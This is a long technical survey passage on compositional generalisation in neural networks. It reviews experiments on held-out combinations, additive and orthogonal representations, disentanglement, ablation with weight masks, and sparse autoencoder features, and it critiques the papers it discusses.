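Performance on a few problems improved without any leaked solutions, perhaps because similar problems appeared under other names. The researchers could not control which operations the programs shared, so equivalence may not explain the whole gain. But two solutions to the same coding problem look like different programs, and a benchmark that puts one in training and the other in the test will overestimate how well a model handles new functions.

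### Checking a claimed success

Anyone who reads that a model has passed a test on held-out combinations should check four things:

- **What the model saw in training.** For a network trained from scratch, the researchers can list it. For a commercial language model they can't, so the test needs newly written tasks, preferably with a version in which meaningless names replace the familiar ones. Unknown training data weaken a success far more than a failure.
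- **Whether the test combinations are equivalent to training ones.** In SCAN, "jump and walk" and "walk after jump" have the same answer. With 80 per cent of the commands in training, about 80 per cent of the test commands that contain "and" or "after" will have such a twin there. Twins can't explain the 93 per cent accuracy after training on 4 per cent of the commands, because few would have been in so small a sample.
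- **How well the training data cover the parts.** It isn't enough that each part occurs somewhere. In the "jump" split, no training command contains "jump twice", so the pairwise divergence is infinite. A success on a split with uniform coverage says little about how the model would do on such a case.
- **Whether the model could use intermediate steps.** Written reasoning, code and calls to other models all let a system solve one familiar piece at a time. If the claim is that the system reasons correctly, the researchers should score the steps as well as the final answer.

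## Holding out combinations in images, and what training data must contain

SCAN commands are already divided into words, but an image network has to learn to separate "blue" from "circle" in a picture of a blue circle before it can recombine them. Ordinary training data may do little to produce this separation. In LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" are rare or missing.

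### A grid of combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh controlled this sparsity directly. They chose two concepts with *n* values each, which gives a grid of *n*² combinations. Training includes *k* combinations from every row and every column, and the rest form the test. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the grid could look like this:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
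|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | test |
| Blue | test | train | train |
| Green | train | test | train |

Other properties, such as position, vary freely within each cell. The network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained from random weights. Two linear classifiers on its last layer predicted the two concepts.

The researchers saved the network repeatedly during training and reported the version that did best on the held-out combinations. They did this deliberately, to give the network its best chance of combining concepts. In practice nobody can pick a model by its score on unseen data, so the failures they report are more convincing than they would otherwise be, and the successes are less convincing.

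With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, networks were almost always right on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent. In most datasets, accuracy fell far more for one concept than for the other. The smallest drops were 3 per cent for the orientation of artificial shapes and 17 per cent for the colour of objects in rendered scenes.

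A drop of 78 per cent leaves the network at about 22 per cent, which is worse than guessing among three digits. In the grid, each colour appears in training with two of the three digits, so the network may have learned to use the colour to rule out the third, which is always the right answer in the test. Fine-tuned CLIP probably fell far below chance on held-out pairs of colour and shape for the same reason.

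### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues next trained on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. However, this experiment used *k* = 1, so each digit appeared in exactly one colour during training. A network could therefore get every training picture right by using the colour alone to name both the colour and the digit, and extra pictures wouldn't correct this. That makes the result weak evidence about the effect of scale. They also ran a version with *k* = 2 on photographs from MPI3D, where extra pictures could in principle have helped, and again found no benefit.

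Their most useful comparison keeps the number of pictures fixed. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, a ResNet-50 scored 66.0 per cent on new combinations when training covered 40 per cent of the possible combinations, and 95.1 per cent when it covered 80 per cent. A vision transformer scored 71.0 and 94.5 per cent. Spreading the same number of pictures over twice as many combinations raised both models' scores by more than 20 percentage points.

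The number of values, *n*, matters too. In one experiment, *n* increased while training left out just one combination per value. This also raises coverage, from 67 per cent at *n* = 3 to 90 per cent at *n* = 10, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But accuracy also tended to rise with *n* when *k* stayed fixed, even though coverage then falls and guessing becomes harder. A plausible explanation is that the shortcut of using colour to rule out digits becomes less useful as *n* grows, because it requires a separate exception for every colour, while a rule for recognising a digit works for all of them.

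### Three phases

As coverage increased, the researchers also measured the additivity of the representations with R-squared and trained linear probes on all combinations, including those the network had never seen.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on new combinations | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Under 80% | Chance | Little |
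| About 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Beginning to appear |
| Above about 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

At the lowest coverage, the network has learned spurious features that don't even identify the concepts. At intermediate coverage, its activations contain enough information to identify both concepts in a new combination, but its own classifiers, trained only on the combinations in the training set, decode that information incorrectly. The shape probe that classified an unseen blue circle as a square made the same kind of mistake.

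The boundaries between the phases are rough, since the paper starts the middle phase at 10 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another. Its R² is computed without whitening and covers only two concepts, so 0.8 is not comparable with the whitened scores of 0.4 to 0.6 for pretrained models. Greater coverage raises both additivity and accuracy, so their rising together does not show that one causes the other.

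### Pretrained networks on the same grid

The researchers repeated the test on frozen pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. Nobody controlled which combinations these networks saw in pretraining, so a held-out combination may be new only to the classifier that reads the network's activations.

One version of the test assumed that the representations were additive. The researchers estimated a vector for each concept value from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the other combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent on at least one concept. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, all the models were nearly perfect on colour but worse on shape.

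They also trained ordinary classifiers on part of the grid, without assuming additivity. These are the results for artificial shapes, using the large versions of both models:

| Model and classifier | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| CLIP, small neural network | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
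| DINOv2, small neural network | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Every pretrained network generally did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but pretraining doesn't remove the need for coverage. The small neural networks beat the linear classifiers throughout this table, so a linear readout misses some of the structure that carries over to new combinations.

### When two combinations per value are enough

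If the representations were perfectly additive, much less coverage would do. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are then enough to build a linear classifier that is right on all the others. In the grid above, the missing red triangle is

*red triangle = red circle + blue triangle − blue circle*

because "blue" and "circle" cancel out. The other two missing cells follow in the same way. These six training combinations have the same pattern as those that left the ResNet-50 unable to name digits, so the network's difficulty was in learning an additive representation, since reading one would have been easy.

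The published proof contains a small error. It says that the 2*n* training combinations determine the 2*n* concept vectors uniquely, but, as in any additive fit, you can subtract a constant vector from every shape vector and add it to every colour vector without changing the sums. The conclusion depends only on the sums, so it still holds.

The pattern of training combinations matters more than the theorem's wording suggests. Suppose red and blue objects are always squares or circles, while green and yellow ones are always triangles or stars. Every value occurs in two combinations, but no chain of additions and subtractions leads to a red triangle. The proof avoids this problem because it uses a pattern that links all the values, as in the grid above. Redhardt and colleagues found the same requirement for modules that combine in mathematical functions.

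The chains between combinations also get longer as the grid grows. With ten values per concept, the shortest chain to some combinations passes through nine others. If each observed vector departs slightly from additivity, those departures accumulate along the chain, so even a nearly additive representation may need more than two combinations per value.

The theorem also assumes that the concept vectors are linearly independent, apart from the shift just described. This assumption is reasonable for unrelated categories but not for properties such as size, whose values may lie along a single line. In the later paper, Uselis and colleagues found that ordered properties in pretrained models usually occupy four dimensions or fewer, however many values they have. A linear classifier may still work in such cases, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

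A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes additivity for the held-out combinations too. If a network has never seen a red triangle, the theorem does not guarantee that the network will represent one as the sum of its components for "red" and "triangle". The theorem shows how few labelled combinations are needed to decode concepts from a representation that is already additive, but the experiments suggest that a network needs many more combinations to form such a representation.

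### Why the angle between factors matters

Additivity guarantees that a correct classifier exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Suppose a layer represents four objects as follows:

| Object | Representation |
|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 2) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1) |

Changing red to blue always adds (1, 1), and changing a circle to a square always adds (0, 1), so the layer is perfectly additive. If a maximum-margin probe for shape is trained without the blue circle, the closest training points from the two classes are the red circle at (0, 0) and the red square at (0, 1). The probe therefore classifies anything with a second coordinate above one half as a square. The blue circle's second coordinate is 1, so the probe misclassifies it.

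Subtracting the first coordinate from the second correctly separates the shapes, giving 1 for squares and 0 for circles. The probe misses this rule because the colour vector points partly in the direction of the shape vector. If changing red to blue added (1, 0) instead, the two vectors would be at right angles, the blue circle would be at (1, 0), and the probe would be right.

### The theorem behind "requires"

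In 2026, Uselis and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, about what a representation must look like if training on any suitable subset of combinations produces a reliable classifier. Their theorem covers *m* concepts with two values each, a frozen encoder, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, this training gradually approaches the maximum-margin boundary.

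A suitable training set can be any 2^(*m*−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. It can also be an anchor combination plus the *m* combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. For ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. The theorem requires two things of every suitable training set:

- **Transfer.** The resulting classifiers are right on every combination.
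- **Stability.** The classifiers give each input exactly the same probabilities, whichever training set they learned from.

Under these conditions, the representations must be additive, and the vector that changes one concept must be perpendicular to the vectors that change the others. For colour, the argument goes like this:

1. A training set built around a red anchor contains only one blue object, the recoloured anchor. As the only member of its class, it must lie exactly on the margin, where its score is −1.
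2. Every blue object has this role in some training set, and every red object has the matching role with a score of +1. Stability means that all the training sets produce the same classifier. Every blue object therefore scores −1 and every red object +1, whatever their other properties.
3. A maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. The equal scores force that line to join an object to its own recoloured version. Recolouring therefore moves every object by the same vector, which makes the representation additive.
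4. Changing an object's shape leaves its colour score the same. The shape vector must therefore run parallel to the colour boundary, perpendicular to the colour vector.

The paper states the result for both kinds of training set but writes out the proof only for those built around an anchor. It also proves the converse, that additive representations with perpendicular factors satisfy both conditions.

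### Whether the title is earned

The conclusion of the theorem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* depends on stability. The theorem therefore does not show that a model needs such representations to answer correctly on new combinations, although most readers would take the title to mean that.

The earlier layer that represents objects as (2*c*, *s*, *cs*), with *c* for colour and *s* for shape, becomes a counterexample if its third coordinate is halved. It is still not additive, but maximum-margin probes trained on any three of the four objects correctly classify both the colour and the shape of the fourth. The probes' confidence changes with the training set, which violates stability.

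Stability requires that retraining leave every probability exactly the same, which few people who ask whether a network generalises would insist on. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also acknowledge that the theorem covers retraining only the classifier, whereas in practice the encoder also has to learn from a single dataset.

The theorem is also restricted to linear classifiers. It still applies if fixed non-linear layers are counted as part of the encoder, but not if those layers are retrained on each training subset. It therefore doesn't cover the small neural networks that beat linear classifiers on DINOv2, which are retrained in this way. The paper proves that stable linear transfer requires linear, orthogonal representations, at least for concepts with two values.

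Another result in the paper supports the word "requires" without assuming stability. Linear classifiers can distinguish all combinations of *m* concepts only if the representation has at least *m* dimensions. For example, if a two-dimensional representation encodes three binary concepts, each concept's classifier has a line as its boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so they cannot separate all eight combinations.

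### The correlation between additivity and generalisation

Separately from its proofs, the same paper reports experiments on pretrained models. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations in each of three datasets and tested them on unseen combinations. Across many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, models with more additive representations had higher accuracy. An encoder with random weights scored lowest on both additivity and accuracy. The correlation persisted when they varied the share of training combinations from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, and when they used CLIP-style captions as classifiers instead of trained probes.

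This is good evidence that R² is a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't show that additivity is necessary or that it causes the better accuracy. A stronger model may score higher on both additivity and accuracy. The method may also link the two, because the researchers computed R² only along the directions that the probes use, so a model whose probes found poor directions could score badly on both.

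Testing whether additivity affects accuracy would require changing how additive a representation is and measuring whether accuracy changes too. The SCAN-like experiment did roughly this in small language transformers by penalising departures from compositional structure, and accuracy improved when the data were noisy. We would learn more from a similar intervention on image encoders than from adding more models to the correlation.

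### Networks with separate factors that still failed

Research on disentanglement also tests the idea. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one property of the input, such as size or position. Such a representation is additive with perpendicular factors, at least on the combinations where it is disentangled, so one might expect it to help with new combinations.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that compresses a picture into a few numbers, called latents, and a decoder that redraws the picture from them. Some of the VAEs had an additional training penalty that encourages disentanglement. The researchers varied how much they left out of dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes:

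- **One small region.** They divided each of five properties into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations of ranges, and removed one. It contained ellipses of certain sizes and angles in one corner.
- **A whole range.** They removed every square in the right half of the picture. Squares still appeared on the left, and other shapes on the right.
- **Values never seen.** They removed everything in the right half. This tests extrapolation, since the network has never seen those positions with any shape.

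All the models could reconstruct images in the small held-out region, but none succeeded in the other two cases. The degree of disentanglement didn't affect which tests they passed, only how they failed. Entangled models drew a blob where the square should have been, while disentangled models drew a familiar shape in the right place.

Even a decoder that received the true property values as its input failed to draw the missing squares. A task that explicitly required recombination didn't help either. In it, the network had to change one property of a picture to match another picture. These were the results, with error as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

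| Left out of training | Disentanglement (1 is perfect) | Error in training | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small region | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Values never seen | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The squares in the right half make up only about a sixth of the possible pictures, so training covered about 83 per cent. In the grid experiments, coverage above 75 per cent usually led to success. The conflict may be explained by two differences that are not reflected in a single coverage percentage. The missing squares form one solid block, whereas the gaps in the grid are spread evenly, and dSprites has only three shapes.

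### Finding where the failure occurs

A failure to draw the square could come from the decoder alone. Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) by examining the latents of highly disentangled models. They found that the encoders also put new combinations in the wrong part of the latent space, often overlapping with familiar ones. The problem remained when they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true value of each property.

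A representation can therefore look perfectly disentangled on the training combinations but lose that structure on new ones, so it matters that the first theorem assumes additivity for every combination.

The encoder may not always be the problem. In a doctoral thesis, Tonnaer found that the encoder of a different kind of VAE often placed new combinations sensibly even when the decoder reconstructed them poorly.

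Montero and colleagues' models did succeed in combining a familiar floor colour with a familiar wall colour, even when training had left out a whole range of such pairs. Floor and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each separately, whereas it has to learn how shape and position interact because they jointly determine the same pixels. The paper's abstract seems to state this result the wrong way round. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still treated interacting properties as the hard case for existing methods.

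*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) helps explain why a decoder can fail even when it is given correct property values. Liang, Qian and colleagues gave networks the exact horizontal and vertical position of a spot and trained them to draw it. The networks failed in regions missing from the training data because their later layers mixed the two coordinates. They generalised well when the architecture or the choice of training data forced them to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels.

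Approaches other than disentanglement have also struggled. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 ways of learning representations, with and without labels. The methods had moderate success on some artificial datasets but performed much worse on more realistic ones.

Some evidence points the other way. Abbasi and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unusual pairs of attribute and object. Uselis and colleagues object that this study estimated the directions for attributes and objects partly from isolated words, which assumes that each word contributes separately to CLIP's representation of a phrase.

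*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the relationship an open debate. It also criticises tests that leave out only one corner of the space of combinations, because a test picture can then share all but one of its relevant properties with a training picture. This makes such tests relatively easy, so the criticism casts more doubt on successes than on failures, such as the VAEs' failure on squares in the right half.

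### Tasks that additive representations cannot solve

Naming a colour or a shape is easy with an additive representation, because the answer depends on one factor. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied what else a linear readout can learn from fixed representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They proved that the readout can only add up values, one for each component and one for each conjunction of components seen in training. For a new combination of two components, the readout has no value for the conjunction, so it can use only the values for the individual components.

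Suppose the right answer is +1 for red squares and blue circles, and −1 for red circles and blue squares. If training leaves out the blue circle, an additive readout predicts

*blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3*

The right answer is +1, so the readout is wrong with high confidence. Better representations of colour and shape would not help, because the rule depends on their combination.

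This limit also separates two kinds of relational reasoning. An additive readout can support Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because it can assign each a speed and compare them. But it can't support the inference that A and C belong to the same group because A belongs with B and B with C, since whether two things match is a property of the pair, like the rule for red squares and blue circles.

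Even when a task can be solved by adding a contribution from each component, a model can learn part of the answer from specific combinations of components instead. That part doesn't carry over to new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory also captured much of the behaviour of deep image networks trained on similar tasks, although those networks can change their representations as they learn.

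### Single neurons and new viewpoints

*When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2022) links networks' success on new combinations to what individual units do. The networks were trained to name both an object's category and the angle it was pictured from, with some pairs of category and viewpoint left out of training. As in the grid experiments, training on more pairs improved accuracy on unseen pairs, even with the same number of pictures.

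They then measured each unit's selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is high if a unit responds much more to its preferred category than to the others, and invariance is high if its response to that category stays the same across viewpoints. As networks became better at new combinations, more of their units specialised, either in category regardless of viewpoint or in viewpoint regardless of category.

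A concept label may not show whether a unit is invariant. The "red" unit in the six-unit layer and the "red square" unit in the phrase book are both perfectly selective for red, since neither responds to any other colour. But only the "red" unit can help with a red shape absent from the network's training data, because it responds equally to every red shape, while the "red square" unit ignores red circles and triangles.

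Madan and colleagues also found that separate networks for category and viewpoint did better on new combinations than one shared network, although sharing helped on familiar ones. In the grid experiments, Uselis and colleagues trained one shared network to name both concepts, and counted sharing among the conditions that favoured the network. If Madan and colleagues' finding carries over, separate networks would have done better, and the grid results may overstate how much coverage is necessary.

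Specialised units are probably not essential, since rotating a layer mixes its units without changing the angles between concept vectors. The theory requires separate directions, which may or may not line up with single units. In the grid experiments, the directions for the two concepts became closer to perpendicular as coverage grew, which looks like the same trend measured across a whole layer.

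A later test casts doubt on invariance as a general explanation. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained networks on images with one distortion at a time, then tested them on images with several. Encouraging the networks to represent an image the same way under every distortion helped only marginally, and the degree of invariance did not correlate with accuracy on the combined distortions. Networks with a separate module for each distortion did better. The experiment measured invariance to distortions across whole representations, so it does not directly contradict the findings on single units and viewpoints. Its results are consistent with the advantage Madan and colleagues found for separate networks.

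## Removing parts of the network to see whether they are used

Some networks are built with a separate module for each property. Ordinary training may produce a similar separation inside a single network, with some weights devoted to colour and others to shape. Researchers look for this with ablation, removing or zeroing part of the network to see which behaviour suffers. Unlike a probe, ablation tests whether the network uses what it encodes.

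In the six-unit toy layer from earlier, zeroing the "red" unit would stop the network from naming the colour of any red object, though the network would still name shapes correctly. In the eight-unit phrase book, zeroing the red-square unit would stop the network from naming either the colour or the shape of red squares, but would not affect red circles. Zeroing units therefore distinguishes the two layers, which a probe cannot do because it reads "red" perfectly from both.

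In an early ablation study from 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units from image networks and found that units that were highly selective for one class mattered no more to accuracy than other units. A unit with a clear label may therefore contribute little to the network's answers, which is a reason not to rely on labels for single units.

Ablation can also mislead. If two units carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, even though the network depends on the pair. If a unit is rarely zero, setting it to zero could cause damage by giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Researchers often replace the activation with its average to reduce this second problem.

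### Isolating one rule and then removing it

A distributed code has no single unit to remove, so Lepori and colleagues removed groups of weights. Their networks solved odd-one-out problems that depend on two rules at once. In one version, each problem has four pictures of two shapes. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The fourth breaks at least one of these rules, and the network has to pick it out. Lepori and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

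1. Train a network on these problems and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask that keeps some weights and zeroes the rest, so that the remaining subnetwork can solve problems in which only "inside" matters.
3. Test the subnetwork on two sets of problems. In one set the odd picture breaks only the "inside" rule, and in the other it breaks only the "contact" rule.
4. Reverse the mask, which deletes the subnetwork and restores everything else, and repeat the test.

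There are too many possible masks to try them all, so step 2 multiplies each weight by *σ(βs)*, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts *s* by ordinary training. *β* rises during training until nearly every multiplier is close to 0 or 1. A small penalty on the weights kept makes the mask as small as possible. Without it, the mask could keep weights that "inside" does not need, and deleting them would also damage "contact".

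The score is accuracy on the "inside" problems minus accuracy on the "contact" problems. A network that handles the rules in separate parts should give a different pattern from one that entangles them:

| | Subnetwork for "inside" on its own | Network without that subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Positive | Negative |
| Entangled | About zero | About zero |

Isolating a subnetwork is weak evidence of modularity by itself. When Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, they also found subnetworks that did better on the target rule than on the other one. A network has millions of weights, so training a mask can create a solution that the network never had. However, deleting these subnetworks did not produce the modular pattern. Random ResNet-50s fell to chance on both rules, and in random copies of BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, the difference between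 the rules often had the wrong sign. The evidence for modularity therefore has to come from the deletion results in the second column of the table.

The language problems used sentences instead of pictures. In one task, the subject and the verb both had to be singular (or both plural). In the other, the same applied to a pronoun such as "himself" and its antecedent, the noun it refers to. These are the results of deleting each subnetwork:

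| Network and task | Rule | Score differs from zero | Score differs from random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet-50, inside and number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-50, contact and number | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | No | No |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| | Verb | No | Yes |
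| BERT-Small, pronoun and antecedent | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| | Antecedent | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the ten results differed from those for random networks, and six of these also differed from zero. The seventh, for the verb rule, probably differed from the random networks only because their scores went in the wrong direction. In Wide ResNet-50, a larger variant, the score differed significantly from zero for only two of six rules, both involving "contact".

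The method favours finding modularity. For each network and rule, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 mask settings and kept the one that gave the clearest modular pattern on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again, which makes the comparison less strict. The positive results show that the weights can be divided in a modular way, but not that most ways of isolating the rule would find such a division.

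The three negative results are harder to dismiss, since the search should have helped, but they have problems too. One of the three ResNet-50s trained on "inside and contact" reached only 76 per cent accuracy, so there was little data for that task. For "contact and number", Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handles contact in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely. This doesn't fit well with their own counts for two of the three networks, where the contact subnetworks had 6 to 8 million weights and the number subnetworks had fewer than 0.7 million. The network may instead have several ways of computing number, and the mask may have found one small one and left the others intact.

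In one ResNet-50, the masks for "inside" and "number" overlapped with an IoU of between 0.03 and 0.12 in the convolutional layers. But the "inside" masks kept about 27 per cent of the weights and the "number" masks about 15 per cent, and two random selections of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that training separated the rules into different weights.

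Vision transformers are missing from these results because none reached the 90 per cent accuracy that Lepori and colleagues required. In a search over 16 configurations, the best accuracy was 86 per cent on "contact and number" and no more than 54 per cent on the other two tasks.

Starting from pretrained weights made the modular pattern more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in ResNet-50. BERT-Small had general pretraining, while the ResNet-50 was pretrained only on pictures from the odd-one-out tasks, so the different results may not reflect a difference between language and vision.

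### Whether the parts are reused

A network can have separable parts and still fail to reuse them in new combinations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tested reuse in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), also by learning masks. In a network trained on both addition and multiplication, they found a different subnetwork for each operation. But a subnetwork found by learning a mask on one part of SCAN or of a mathematics dataset often failed on another part. They concluded that networks do not recombine subroutines flexibly enough for full compositional generalisation.

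Lepori and colleagues reply that this study did not look for a subnetwork that carries out one specific operation. In SCAN, for example, it could have looked for a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. This criticism is fair, because a subnetwork for a whole set of commands contains many operations, and its failure elsewhere doesn't show which of them the network could not reuse. But Lepori and colleagues did not test reuse, because their networks saw every relevant combination of rules in training. They leave the link between modular structure and compositional generalisation to future work. The two studies are compatible, because training can separate two rules without making either one available in new settings.

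In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) looked for subnetworks that do generalise. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. As in COGS, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in training, but described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects in the test. The researchers then learned a mask for each kind of new sentence.

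| Task and position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on examples of the new structures, so these structures were no longer held out for the subnetworks. The result therefore may not show a hidden ability that the rest of the network obscures. They cite evidence that masks of this kind learn little of a task themselves, but masks have also succeeded on random networks, which is a reason for caution.

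Kumon and Yanaka also removed information, rather than weights, using a method called concept erasure. It changes the activations in each layer as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to predict a concept better than a constant guess. For indirect objects, erasing information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero in both tasks. Erasing grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, had the same effect for logical formulas but not for translation. They conclude that the subnetworks use syntax together with a non-compositional shortcut acquired early in training. The shortcut was not apparent from the subnetworks' high accuracy on new structures.

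### Sparse autoencoders and additive effects

Masks and concept erasure require a researcher to name the rule or concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes

*F(x) = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)*

and then reconstructs *x* as *W_d F(x) + b_d*. The matrices *W_e* and *W_d* and the constants *b_e* and *b_d* are learned. The function *τ* sets negative or small values to zero, so only a few features are active for any one input. There are many more features than units in the layer, and each column of *W_d* is the direction of one feature. People often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

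The reconstruction is additive by design, but the effects of features on the model's behaviour need not be, because later layers are non-linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features in one layer. They removed a feature by subtracting its contribution, the vector *zd*, where *z* is the feature's activation and *d* is its direction. They did this for 384 random subsets of the 16 features and measured the model's response each time, such as how much higher it scored the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.

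An additive model predicts the response as a constant plus one fixed effect for each feature kept. The first-order residual is the share of variation that the best such model leaves unexplained:

*residual = average squared error / variance of the response*

For two features A and B, each kept half the time, this equals *Δ²/(16V)*. Here *V* is the variance, and *Δ* is the response with both features, minus the response with A alone, minus the response with B alone, plus the response with neither. Suppose the responses are as follows:

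| Features kept | Response | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4 | 3.75 |

Then *Δ* is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and *V* is 2.1875, so the residual is 1/35, or about 0.03. The residual can be this small even when the interaction is substantial. Here, A and B together raise the response by 4, a third more than the 3 that their separate effects add up to. If the response were 1 with both features and 0 otherwise, the residual would still be only 1/3, although neither feature would have any effect alone.

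Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three language models: Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. As a baseline, they replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same space. This resembles the rotation test that Bau and colleagues applied to single units, but it measures effects on behaviour instead of matches with labels.

The median residual was lower for the SAE features than for the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.0218 for the SAE features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. In two settings, the medians were nearly equal. In one of these, where Mistral-7B compared the sizes of numbers, they were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features did better than the typical mixture on only 54 per cent of prompts.

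The comparison shows that behaviour is simpler to describe in terms of SAE features than in terms of arbitrary mixtures of them, but it doesn't show that the features are parts that combine well. If one feature accounts for the whole response, the response has only two possible values, so an additive model fits it perfectly, however non-linear the later layers are. A rotation spreads that feature over 16 mixtures, and the same non-linearity then appears as interaction between the mixtures. The SAE features may therefore do better partly because a few of them dominate. A baseline with equally concentrated effects would help to rule this out.

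The residual also depends on the layer. On a name-copying task in Gemma-3 4B, it fell from 0.112 in layer 9 to 0.012 in layer 29. Later layers have less computation after them, and the residual would be exactly zero if that computation were linear. The residuals of the random mixtures also fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, so much of the trend is unrelated to the features. Removing only half of each contribution usually lowered the residual too, which is expected because smaller changes keep the later layers closer to linear.

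### Interactions between pairs of features

Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets by response, which rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. The additive model had already ranked the subsets almost correctly, so the pair terms added little in practice in these settings.

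They made a much larger difference to steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that an earlier study had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They tried 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 questions, used half of the combinations to fit the models and tested on the other half:

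| Model of the effects | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Single features and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Measuring each feature separately and adding up the effects is therefore a poor way to choose which combination to use. The residual is far higher than in the removal experiments, but the two values are not directly comparable. Steering adds directions at many layers at once, and accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, which makes the response less smooth.

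The improvement also varied across the exam's 14 subjects. Rank fidelity rose most in chemistry, from 0.317 to 0.713, but fell in economics, engineering, law and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, and the model with pairs had 137 coefficients instead of 17, so overfitting could explain the declines.

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of a smaller model. Reconstruction error, the usual quality measure for SAEs, had almost no correlation with how often an additive prediction got the direction of a change wrong (between −0.11 and −0.01 across three behaviours). The correlations for the first-order residual were higher, at 0.27 to 0.43.

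### Features that disappear when concepts combine

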